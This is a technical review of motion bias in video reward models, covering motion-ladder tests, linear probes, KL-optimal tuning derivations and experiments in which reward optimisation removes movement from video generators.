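VisionReward scored a still clip, made by repeating one frame of a video, above the original video in about seven cases out of ten. VideoReward did so in fewer than two out of ten for most frames. The choice of frame made little difference, so the result does not depend on the opening frame being unusually clean.

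Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model calculates its overall score. VisionReward's developers used logistic regression on people's overall choices to find the weight of each aspect, so any motion bias in those choices passes into the weights. VideoReward averages its separate scores instead. A table in the VisionReward paper shows that human preference correlates negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness over time. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers should collect labels for each aspect and train models to predict those rather than a single overall preference. They call their analysis preliminary and did not test the explanation by changing VisionReward's weights.

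### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, ran a more detailed test on edited videos. In this task, a user supplies a video and an instruction, such as a change of clothing, and the person in the video should carry on walking. The team took 120 edits from VE-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings, and arranged four versions of each into what they call a motion ladder:

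- the original edit;
- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice;
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times;
- a frozen clip, which repeats the first frame throughout.

All four versions are the same length. The two hold versions cover the same action, but the picture stands still between jumps. The capture rate is the share of edits for which one of the three altered versions gets the highest score. Because three of the four versions are altered, random scoring would give a capture rate of 75 per cent.

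| Scorer | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Capture rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO temporal consistency | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100 |
| DINO temporal consistency | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100 |
| Composite reward | – | – | – | – | 97 |
| Composite without temporal consistency | – | – | – | – | 62 |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80 |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76 |
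| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98 |
| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22 |

The composite reward combines measures of how well an edit follows the instruction, how much of the source video it preserves and how consistent it is over time. Li and colleagues assembled it from existing measures, so its overall capture rate of 97 per cent is not a result for a reward model in wide use. The rate was at least 93 per cent for each of the eight editing models that produced the clips. Removing the temporal measures lowered the overall rate to 62 per cent, which is below the rate for random scoring. The same change lowered the rate from 100 to 83 per cent on a second set of edits, made by a system called UniVideo.

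The rates for VideoScore and for VideoReward's overall score are close to the 75 per cent expected by chance. They show that neither model reliably ranks the original first, but not that both score still clips much higher. The two models differ somewhat when each edit is compared directly with the original. VideoScore scored the original above hold-2 in 58 per cent of cases and above the frozen clip in 50 per cent, which is close to chance. VideoReward did so in only 35 and 43 per cent of cases, and with 120 edits, chance alone is unlikely to produce a figure as low as 35 per cent.

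VideoReward's motion-quality score rises when the movement is removed, from −0.65 on the original clip to −0.13 on the frozen one, a gain of 0.52, while its text-alignment score falls by 0.59. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall score, but the separate scores do differ between the two versions.

A likely reason is that "motion quality" covers both how correct the movement is and how much of it there is, and a clip without movement contains no incorrect movement. Wu and colleagues had avoided VideoReward as an evaluation measure because they wanted to measure smoothness and strength of movement separately. Li and colleagues also tried three alterations outside the ladder. The original scored higher for motion quality 57 per cent of the time when they froze the middle 40 per cent of a clip, and 69 per cent of the time when they inserted four short freezes. When they slowed the action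 smoothly to a fifth of its speed, the original scored higher only 11 per cent of the time. The score thus penalises some local stops but rewards a loss of movement spread over the whole clip.

These results complicate Wu and colleagues' advice to train on separate aspects, because a score for a single aspect can have a strong motion bias of its own. VideoReward also ranked the original above the frozen clip about 80 per cent of the time in Wu and colleagues' test, but only 43 per cent on the ladder. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues' prompts asked for vigorous action, so a frozen clip failed to match the text and lost points on text alignment. An editing instruction may mention only the change of clothing, which a frozen clip can still show. Neither team tested this explanation, and the clips also came from different generators.

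### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people on ordinary pairs of clips. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on a large public set of such pairs. The table leaves out ties.

| Reward model | Agreement on visual quality (%) | Agreement on text alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 47.7 | 50.3 |
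| VisionReward | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| VideoReward | 75.6 | 72.2 |

VideoScore performs poorly here, which is consistent with its random-looking behaviour on the ladder. VideoReward is much more accurate, but it has an advantage because its developers built this test set. However, its motion-quality score, which this comparison does not cover, has the highest capture rate of any learned score on the ladder.

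Of the three rewards, the composite reward agrees best with human quality ratings on the unaltered VE-Bench edits, with a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for VideoReward and 0.18 for VideoScore. It still ranks an altered clip first 97 per cent of the time.

Both results are possible because ordinary clips differ in many ways at once. On the same unaltered edits, Li and colleagues found almost no relation between movement and human ratings; the correlation was −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. A scorer can therefore penalise movement and lose little accuracy, as long as it judges the other qualities well. The weakness appears only when the clips being compared differ only in movement.

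The near-zero correlation also suggests that annotators have little bias towards still clips when they rate edited videos. The source video largely determines what should move, so they may less often have to choose between a clean still clip and a flawed one with more motion.

### Why temporal-consistency scores peak on a frozen clip

Temporal-consistency measures are meant to catch flicker, sudden colour changes and objects that change shape. They measure how much neighbouring frames differ, but movement also makes frames differ.

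DINO is a vision network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. A DINO consistency score compares these descriptions across frames, usually neighbouring ones, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they are identical. All frames in a frozen clip are identical, so it scores 1. Real footage of a moving subject scores lower, even when it is well filmed.

The warping error is meant to allow for movement. The program estimates the optical flow with RAFT, uses it to shift the pixels of one frame to their expected positions in the next, and measures the remaining difference. Correct movement still leaves a difference when a turning head uncovers pixels that were not visible before, fast limbs blur, or the flow estimate contains errors. A frozen clip avoids all of these, and its error in the table is 0.03, compared with 33.20 for the original.

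Partial repetition also raises the score, although the jumps between different frames become larger. In a hold-2 clip, half of the neighbouring pairs are exact copies with a DINO similarity of 1. If the score averages over neighbouring frames, the reported average of 0.919 means that the other half, which jump two frames ahead, have a similarity of about 0.84, compared with an average of 0.869 for a single step in the original. Doubling the jump thus lowers a pair's similarity by only about 0.03, while copying a frame raises it by 0.13. For hold-4, the same calculation gives a similarity of 0.80 across a jump of four frames, but three quarters of the pairs are copies.

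Smooth slow motion has a similar effect without any repeated frames. When Li and colleagues slowed the edits to a fifth of their speed and blended neighbouring frames to fill the gaps, DINO consistency was higher for the slowed version in 97.5 per cent of cases. A generator can therefore raise this type of score without freezing a clip, because any reduction in speed makes neighbouring frames more alike.

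### What people choose when only the timing differs

Li and colleagues also recruited 25 raters online and collected 500 votes on 100 pairs of clips, drawn from 30 source videos. The raters saw each pair under its editing instruction and chose the clip that followed the instruction better.

| The original against | Votes for the original (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 96 | 92–98 |
| Hold-4 | 98 | 94–99 |
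| A clip with movement borrowed from another video | 100 | 97–100 |
| A second genuine edit (control) | 62 | 48–74 |

The raters rejected the borrowed movement every time; it was coherent but did not belong to the scene. They were not simply choosing the clip that moved more. In the control pairs, where neither clip was altered, the votes were consistent with an even split.

The automatic scores often did not match these choices. Across the 90 pairs that contained an altered clip, the composite reward matched the majority of raters 32 per cent of the time, VideoReward's motion-quality score 23 per cent, VideoScore 46 per cent and VideoReward's overall score 53 per cent.

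The raters chose the original 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but this does not contradict the claim that annotators favour still clips, because the two groups faced different choices. In ordinary preference data, the clips come from separate runs of the generator, and the livelier one is often more flawed. A hold version consists entirely of frames from the original, so a bent hand in one clip is almost always in the other. With the flaws nearly equal, the raters had little to judge apart from the timing. These pairs correspond to the rows of the worked example in which both clips are clean or both are flawed. In those rows, people choose the moving clip 90 per cent of the time, even though still clips win overall.

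One limitation of the study is that the hold versions keep the overall speed of the action but make it jerky, so raters may have objected to the stutter and not to a lack of movement. The scored pairs included no frozen clips and no smooth slow motion, which is closer to what a tuned generator might produce. The votes show that people easily notice a change that the automatic scores miss or reward, but not how much visual quality people would give up for a livelier clip.

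### What a linear probe finds inside a reward model

A reward model may give the wrong score because its network has lost the relevant information or because the final scoring step doesn't use it. A linear probe helps distinguish these cases. Researchers train a classifier that can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the network's last layers. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in that layer in an easily readable form.

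Li and colleagues applied this test to their own base reward model, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B and trained on about 7,700 human-rated edits. They trained one classifier to distinguish original edits from frozen clips, and others to distinguish originals from each hold version. They always tested a classifier on a source video it had not seen in training.

The classifier recognised frozen clips with 96.2 per cent accuracy, but hold-2 and hold-4 clips with only 52.9 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In the network's internal representation, the average frozen clip was also farther from the average original (13.83 units) than the average hold-2 clip was (1.00).

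Before any further training, however, the same model scored the original above the frozen clip only 57 per cent of the time. The network's features held most of the information needed to detect complete freezing, but the score barely reflected it. When the team trained the model on pairs from the ladder, that figure rose to 73 per cent, but its success on hold-2 stayed at 47 per cent. This would be expected if the features barely record the mild change, so the team gave a later version of the model the differences between frames as an extra input.

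Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, had the same difficulty when Li and colleagues asked it to rate the UniVideo edits from 1 to 7. It gave frozen clips the lowest rating for every source video, with an average of 3.71. But on average it rated the hold-4 clips the same as the originals, at 5.29, and the hold-2 clips slightly higher, at 5.38.

One possible reason is that many such models sample only a few frames per second. Wang and colleagues process video at two frames per second. For footage at 24 frames per second, the sampled frames are twelve frames apart, and hold-2 shifts each by at most one frame, so the model would receive almost the same pictures for both versions. The low sampling rate cannot fully explain the results for every reward model, because VideoReward's separate scores change clearly between the original and hold-2. Li and colleagues also caution that the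 probe covers one model and one simple type of classifier, and does not prove that all information about movement is missing.

### Why averaging an image reward over frames cannot register movement

Reward models for single images, such as HPSv3, reach the same blind spot by a shorter route. For a video with frames $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and an image reward $r$, the frame-averaged score is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t)$$

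This formula does not depend on the order of the frames, so playing the clip backwards or shuffling its frames leaves the score unchanged. It also includes no comparison between frames, so no term in it rewards motion.

As an invented example, suppose an image reward scores four frames of a runner at 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, with lower scores for frames in which the legs blur. The clip's score is the average, 0.75. Freezing the clip on its second frame would lower the score to 0.60, and freezing it on the fourth would raise it to 0.90. Freezing it on the best frame can never lower the score, because the highest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. This is true for any clip and any image reward averaged over frames, however accurate the reward is on single pictures.

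Li and colleagues make the same structural point about EditReward and EditScore, two reward models for edited images, though they did not measure a capture rate for either. The size of the advantage depends on how the image reward scores blur and awkward intermediate poses. If it gives these low scores, the average will be higher for clips without them, and the easiest way to avoid them is to reduce motion.

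People cannot see such differences in single frames either. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, includes clips in which a generator has redrawn the frames between fixed keyframes, changing the movement but not the quality of individual frames. Raters preferred the unaltered clip in 17 of the 20 video pairs on which they reached a decision. When shown corresponding single frames, they preferred the unaltered version in none of 17 pairs. In a further check on 45 clips, raters compared the frames where the two versions differed most. They judged 41 of the pairs equal, and the other four split three to one.

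## How optimising the reward removes motion

A small bias in the reward can cause a large loss of movement. In the worked example on preference labels, still clips won 58 per cent of the pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.33. A generator that matched the raters' choices would make only slightly more still clips than moving ones. Tuning instead keeps shifting probability towards higher-scoring clips until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

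### The best solution under a KL penalty

When the objective includes a KL penalty, the end point is the solution from which DPO starts: the reference model's probability for each clip, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. It follows from the objective for a single prompt:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

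The second average is the KL distance, and $\beta$ sets its price. Both averages run over the same clips, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

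The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every generator. A KL distance is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best solution. For any two clips $a$ and $b$, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The score gap therefore has an exponential effect, which a small $\beta$ magnifies. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw this in practice in *SHIFT*, a study of motion loss in generators that animate a given image, where a smaller $\beta$ raised the reward faster and led to more reward hacking.

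### A gap of 0.3

Suppose half of a generator's clips move and half are still, and each still clip scores 0.3 higher than each moving one. These numbers are invented, but the 0.3 gap is close to the one in the labelling example.

| $\beta$ | Factor in favour of still clips | Moving clips after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 42.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.72 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 0.2 |

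With $\beta=1$, the tuned generator makes still clips 57.4 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose a still clip over a moving one equally often, so at this setting the generator reproduces the raters' preference. At $\beta=0.1$, the same preference leads the generator to make still clips nearly all the time.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. At $\beta=0.1$, the shift to still clips raises the average reward by 0.136 and incurs a penalty of only 0.050. The penalty measures the generator's overall change, and changing the proportions of two kinds of clip it already makes is a fairly small change. Without any penalty, as in DanceGRPO's default setting, the best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring clips, and how close the generator gets to this depends mainly on when training stops.

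Real clips are not simply moving or still. Suppose instead that movement follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the score falls by $k$ for each extra pixel of movement. Multiplying the distribution by $e^{-km/\beta}$, where $m$ is the movement, leaves its width unchanged and lowers its mean by

$$\frac{k\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If movement averages 12 pixels with a standard deviation of 3, each extra pixel lowers the reward by 0.05 points, and $\beta=0.1$, then optimisation reduces average movement by 4.5 pixels, to 7.5. At the threshold for 832 × 480 video, 11.25 pixels, the share of clips that count as dynamic (Dynamic Degree) falls from 60 to 11 per cent. That is a drop of more than four fifths, although average movement falls by little more than a third.

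### Tuning on HPSv3 alone

Fu and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3 alone, using DiffusionNFT, FlowAWR and Flash-GRPO, a GRPO method that updates one randomly chosen sampling step per group of clips. They tested each tuned generator on 300 held-out prompts, with clips of about five seconds. The last two columns give VideoReward scores, which were not used in training.

| Generator | HPSv3 | Dynamic Degree | Motion quality | Text alignment |
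|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 | −0.66 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 | −0.51 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 | −0.65 |

Optimisers that raised the reward more also removed more motion from the generator's clips. After tuning with FlowAWR, only about one clip in twenty counted as dynamic. The team's nine other measures were all higher than for the untuned generator, though text alignment rose by only 0.01, so a developer who checked only those nine would have missed the loss of motion. VisionReward's score, which was also not used in training, rose from 1.26 to 5.11.

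VideoReward's motion-quality score is particularly misleading here because it rose from −0.34 to 0.47 while Dynamic Degree fell by 90%. The score also rose when Li and colleagues froze finished clips, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining movement looks better. Text alignment was best for DiffusionNFT and fell back almost to its starting value for FlowAWR, possibly because clips with hardly any movement cannot show the actions in their prompts.

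The loss of motion is more surprising because the reward averaged only the best-scoring 30 per cent of frames, about 24 out of 81. A clip could therefore contain many blurred frames without losing points, which should weaken the incentive to freeze. Some incentive remains, because freezing a clip on its best frame still doesn't lower its score.

FlowAWR starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and sets its equivalent of $\beta$ to the standard deviation of the rewards in the current batch. If still clips scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than moving ones, the odds of a still clip would rise by a factor of only 1.35. However, the reference in this formula is the sampling copy, a moving average of the weights in training, so it changes as the generator does. If ten rounds in a row each reached their optimum with the same gap, the odds would rise by a factor of 20.1, and a generator that began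 with half its clips moving would end with 4.7 per cent moving. DiffusionNFT updates its sampling copy in a similar way, so this can explain why both methods take the generator far from its starting point, but not why FlowAWR takes it further.

Flash-GRPO fits the pattern less well. It lost 20 points of Dynamic Degree while gaining 0.41 in HPSv3, whereas FlowAWR lost 44 points while gaining 3.40. Motion may be among the first things that optimising the reward removes, or Flash-GRPO may remove some of it for reasons unrelated to the reward. There is only one result for each optimiser, on one small generator, which is too little to decide between these explanations.

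Fu and colleagues also tuned the generator directly on VideoReward's motion-quality score. The reward rose but Dynamic Degree fell again, so the loss of motion does not depend on scoring frames one at a time. When they kept HPSv3 and added a reward for movement measured with RAFT, the decline slowed but did not stop.

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes the same tendency in a large generator from the Chinese company Meituan. During development, the model produced static outputs when HPSv3 was the only reward, and the report includes sample frames. Because change over time can lower frame scores, the developers introduced the top-30-per-cent rule, which Fu and colleagues later adopted, to limit that effect. They also trained with several rewards at once, including a motion-quality model based on VideoReward. They fine-tuned this model on their own labels and on greyscale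 video so that colour could not influence the score. They report that this motion reward counteracted the static tendency. Fu and colleagues' run used VideoReward's motion score without that extra training and without other rewards, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Three ways of optimising an edit

Li and colleagues applied several rewards to video editing and varied how strongly the optimiser could act on them. The weakest method, best-of-N selection, has the editing system make several versions and uses the reward only to pick one. It caused no comparable loss of movement. Selection can return a frozen clip only if one of the candidates is frozen, and the candidates here were ordinary edits that UniVideo made under different settings. Li and colleagues therefore limit the result to the clips they sampled.

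In latent optimisation, the network's weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the starting noise of a single clip. The team did this in two phases:

1. For 40 steps, they adjusted the noise until the clip's appearance matched that of a reference edit.
2. For another 80 steps, they raised the composite reward but capped its appearance terms, so that further gains could come only from its temporal-consistency term.

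During the second phase, measured movement fell 55 per cent, from 0.044 to 0.020. Over the same steps, CLIP-T, an automatic measure of how well a clip matches its text, rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The ratings of a general vision-language model did not reflect the lost movement.

The strongest method was fine-tuning with DRaFT-1, the single-step version of DRaFT. Li and colleagues ran it separately for each source video, on UniVideo and on CogVideoX-2b, a small open video generator. The table shows how much movement changed under each reward. The UniVideo figures cover only the edits that moved noticeably before tuning.

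| Reward | UniVideo (%) | CogVideoX-2b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61 | +19 |
| VideoScore | −21 | −42 |
| RAFT flow | −35 | −88 |

Five of the six combinations lost movement. CLIP-T rose slightly in four of those five, so a check on prompt-following would not have revealed the loss. The reward built on RAFT's flow estimates protected movement no better than the others. As with the warping error, using RAFT does not by itself preserve movement.

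The exception is the composite reward, which cut movement by 61 per cent on UniVideo but, despite its strong bias on the motion ladder, increased it by 19 per cent on CogVideoX-2b. The KL formula may explain this. It scales the probabilities of clips that the generator can already produce, so the outcome depends on those clips' content as well as their scores. If CogVideoX-2b could most easily score higher by matching the instruction better, its movement could have increased as a side effect. Li and colleagues conclude only that the loss depends on the combination of reward and generator.

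The samples are small. On CogVideoX-2b, movement fell in all eight source videos with the RAFT reward and in seven of them with VideoScore. Across all the UniVideo edits, the composite reward reduced movement by 28 per cent, less than half the reduction in the livelier subset. That subset may contain only six videos, because the composite and the team's own reward differed in the same direction on every video in it, and the reported significance level of 0.016 is what six out of six would give.

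### Earlier signs

*VisionReward* (2024) is one of two papers from that year that recorded a fall in movement before motion collapse had a name. It used the total score from its reward model, also called VisionReward, to choose preference pairs, then trained CogVideoX-5B on them with DPO. The reward model's score for movement fell from 0.053 to 0.034, while its overall score rose from 4.303 to 4.515. Under a stricter rule, which required the winner of each pair to score at least as well on every aspect, the movement score fell only to 0.042. With MaPO, another preference-training method, the movement score was almost unchanged at 0.052, but the overall score did not improve.

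*VideoDPO* (2024) has more mixed results. For each of 10,000 prompts, it generated four clips, scored them with a weighted sum of automatic measures, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring clips as a DPO pair.

| Generator | Dynamic Degree before | Dynamic Degree after | VBench total before | VBench total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 42.50 | 32.64 | 80.44 | 81.93 |
| T2V-Turbo | 27.78 | 29.86 | 80.95 | 81.80 |
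| CogVideo | 31.25 | 38.89 | 79.30 | 79.80 |

VideoCrafter2 lost movement even though the score included it. According to the supplement to *VideoDPO*, Dynamic Degree had a weight of 4 out of a total of 25, while smoothness, lack of flicker and subject consistency, which all tend to be higher in calm clips, had a combined weight of 12. The results do not strongly suggest that this imbalance was the cause. VideoCrafter2's smoothness and subject consistency also fell, and its largest gains were in the content of the scenes. The other two generators gained movement under the same weighting.

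A lower Dynamic Degree does not prove reward hacking, because viewers may accept less movement if the picture is better. Ten people compared clips for 20 prompts from four versions of VideoCrafter2. They chose the version tuned with VideoDPO 46 per cent of the time and the untuned one 14 per cent. The study is very small, but it suggests that VideoDPO improved the clips. Nobody has reported a similar study of the FlowAWR clips, whose Dynamic Degree fell from 48.61 to 4.86.

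### Motion loss without a reward

Fine-tuning can remove movement even when no reward is involved. Ye and colleagues trained SVD, an open generator that animates a given first frame, on about 4,000 clips of real video with the ordinary training loss. Its Dynamic Degree fell from 67 to 33 and a separate motion score fell from 4.39 to 2.69, while its average score for appearance rose from 83.68 to 85.07. The motion score of Wan2.2-TI2V, a newer model with five billion parameters, also fell, from 2.96 to 1.94.

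Both generators also came closer to real footage on the Fréchet Video Distance, a standard measure that compares sets of generated and real clips. Ye and colleagues attribute this improvement to the measure's low sensitivity to movement. They attribute the reduced motion to the training objective, which has no explicit term for preserving the amount of movement and so lets the generator drift towards stable, nearly static clips.

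This raises another possible explanation for the results on Wan2.1-1.3B. DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR adapt the loss used in supervised training, so tuning with them may remove motion whatever the reward. The comparison is imperfect because SVD and Wan2.2-TI2V receive a first frame that they can repeat, while Wan2.1-1.3B starts from text alone.

Clips made with latent optimisation lost 55 per cent of their movement as the reward rose. Latent optimisation leaves the network's weights unchanged, so this result is hard to reconcile with the rival explanation that fine-tuning causes the loss of motion.

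The most useful test changes the reward and keeps the tuning procedure fixed. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports three such GRPO runs on Wan2.1-T2V-14B, which is about ten times the size of the model Fu and colleagues used. The runs shared the same prompts and settings, including a small KL penalty. UnifiedReward-Flex builds on UnifiedReward-Think, the comparison model in Pref-GRPO, and adapts its criteria to each prompt.

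| Reward | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 58.6 |
| VideoReward | 41.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 70.8 |

Of the three generators tuned with GRPO, only the one tuned on VideoReward lost much movement, which suggests that the loss depends on the reward and not on GRPO alone. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because UnifiedReward-Flex supplied win rates from pairwise comparisons, while VideoReward gives each clip a score. Still, a gap of 29 points between two rewards is large, and it shows that motion loss also occurs in a much bigger generator. The effect also varied with the reward in the fine-tuning runs on CogVideoX-2b, where the same procedure changed movement by −88 to +19 per cent.

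Supervised training lowered the SVD model's motion score from 4.39 to 2.69. In Ye and colleagues' other experiments, preference tuning the same model barely changed the score, which was 4.44 after Flow-GRPO and 4.34 after DenseDPO. Updating this generator's weights therefore need not make it static. However, these experiments aimed to improve movement, so they do not show what a reward such as HPSv3 would do to SVD.

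The tuning procedure itself, rather than the reward, may still account for part of the loss of motion in some runs. Fu and colleagues did not include a run with a constant or random reward, which would have isolated the procedure's effect. This control would matter most for Flash-GRPO, where Dynamic Degree fell by 20 points although the reward hardly rose.

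## What happens when the generator leaves the reward model's training data

Motion bias makes a reward model misjudge ordinary clips. Even without this bias, a reward model can misjudge clips unlike those it was trained on, because nothing in training corrected its scores for them. It will score some of these clips far too high. Tuning pushes the generator towards high scores, so the generator can end up making clips unlike any in the reward model's training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

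As an invented example, suppose sharpness ranged from 0 to 1 in the labelled clips and people always chose the sharper one. A reward model that scores each clip by its sharpness would rank every labelled pair correctly. Suppose people also dislike anything sharper than 1.2. The labels could not show this, because no labelled clip was that sharp. A generator that reaches a sharpness of 3 would then score three times as high as any labelled clip could, even though people would dislike the result.

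Under the KL formula, this takes a larger scoring error than motion bias does. A generator already makes many still clips, so a small score gap is enough to make them dominate. If it makes a strange kind of clip once for every million normal ones, the strange clips would need to score 1.38 points higher to become as common as the normal ones at $\beta=0.1$. An error that large is unlikely within the range of the labels, but nothing limits the error outside that range. Without a KL penalty, even a small error may be enough to make the strange clips common.

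A reward model can be mismatched to the generator before tuning begins. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* that a reward model trained on real footage is less reliable on generated samples, and that the mismatch can grow as tuning changes the generator's output.

### Scoring a clip before it is finished

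The most detailed study of this failure in video concerns latent reward models. To use the gradient of an ordinary video reward model, developers must decode a nearly finished clip into pixels and send the gradient back through the decoder. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran out of memory when they tried this with all 81 frames of a clip.

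A latent reward model for video, like those for still images, scores the compressed, noisy clip directly. Mi and colleagues built theirs from the first eight blocks of a video generator. A small attention module condenses the blocks' features into a single vector, which a small network turns into a score. They trained the model on about 24,000 clips generated by Wan2.1-14B. Professional annotators had marked the motion in each clip as acceptable or unacceptable. During training, the team added a random amount of noise to each clip and kept its label.

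The latent reward model matched the annotators' labels 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for VideoReward, which was not trained on this data. Tuning with it took 51 seconds per step for all 81 frames, while a pixel-based version that decoded only the first frame took 72 seconds. The latent reward can also guide the early denoising steps, when a clip's layout and movement take shape.

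The generator's own features need little adaptation to judge videos. In *Through the PRISM*, Wu, Po and colleagues (2026) kept the generator frozen and trained only 21.8 million added parameters. Their reward model beat pixel-based ones on very noisy clips and was competitive with eight-billion-parameter models on clean clips.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, argue that generators exploit latent rewards especially quickly, for three reasons:

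- A latent is continuous, so tiny changes to individual channels can move the score. A language model can only swap whole tokens.
- No decoder stands between the generator and the reward, so a change can raise the score without improving the picture.
- The gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. If the reward model shares the generator's blocks, it also passes through the very features that determine the score.

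The damage is also easy to overlook because developers do not normally decode or inspect the noisy intermediate states. Liu and colleagues, who studied latent rewards for still images, add that these rewards may underweight pixel-level artifacts, which tuning could then amplify. Su and colleagues did not tune the same generator on a pixel-based reward for comparison, so only these arguments support the claim about speed.

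### Tuning against a frozen latent reward

Su and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. Their reward model uses the generator's first eight blocks and a small scoring head, which they trained on preference pairs from VideoDPO and then froze. They call the clips in these pairs "real", apparently meaning only that the clips came from the dataset and not from the generator being tuned. "Dataset clips" is a safer name, because VideoDPO built its pairs from generated clips.

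One run added the ordinary flow-matching loss on dataset clips as an anchor, which kept the generator close to the dataset. The last three columns below come from 256 dataset clips and 256 generated clips at the same noise level. Spread is the distance from generated clips to their ten nearest neighbours in the reward model's features, relative to the same distance for dataset clips.

| Step | Reward | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Score of dataset clips | Score of generated clips | Spread |
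|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.74 |

The reward rose while Dynamic Degree fell by more than half. Generated clips also became more alike in the features that the reward head takes as input. In a larger sample from a frozen-reward run, generated and dataset clips separated almost completely, and only 1.3 per cent of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group. Dataset clips covered the whole range of scores, while generated clips scored about 0.9 and clustered beyond the high-scoring end of the dataset, where the reward model had not been trained.

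Su and colleagues conclude that the generator left the reward model's training data and that this was the central cause of the damage. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Between steps 500 and 1,000, Dynamic Degree halved, but the spread hardly changed. A reward model biased against motion could also produce a cluster of high-scoring still clips, and VideoDPO's labels gave heavy weight to measures that favour calm footage. Scoring frozen copies of the dataset clips would have tested for this bias, but Su and colleagues do not report doing so.

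A run without the anchor gives clearer evidence that the generator left the reward model's training data. The reward rose to about 0.95 within about 20 updates. The clips began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. A preference for still clips cannot explain the grid patterns, but they could appear if the reward model had never learned to penalise them.

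The speed of the failure also depended on which of the generator's blocks supplied the reward model's features. With features from block 8, tuning lasted 850 updates before Dynamic Degree fell below 30. With blocks 12, 4 and 16, it lasted 510, 420 and 290 updates. This order matches how well the reward models' scores correlated with imaging quality on generated clips, but not their accuracy on held-out preference pairs, where block 4 was the worst. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected under distribution shift, since accuracy on familiar clips is a poor guide to accuracy on the clips that tuning produces.

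### Two results for step 500

Su and colleagues report two different results for a frozen reward at step 500. In the run above, Dynamic Degree is 54.17 and imaging quality is 67.07. In their comparison with other methods, the figures are 67.06 and 60.01. They do not explain the difference, but they say in the appendix that the second result comes from Mi and colleagues' pipeline with a frozen reward, so it is probably from a separate run.

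The 67.06 also looks like a misprint for 68.06. The team counted how many of 72 clips moved, and 49 moving clips would give 68.06 per cent, but no whole number of clips gives 67.06. The appendix lists the same run at 0.681. With that correction, the second run kept all its motion but lost eight points of imaging quality, whereas the first lost 14 points of Dynamic Degree and less than one point of imaging quality. A frozen latent reward can therefore damage the picture before it reduces motion.

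The appendix also reports no clear upward trend in the reward over 2,500 updates with the anchor, which is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in the table. The checkpoints in the table may come from yet another run, or noise in the training curve may hide the trend.

### A frozen latent reward that increased motion

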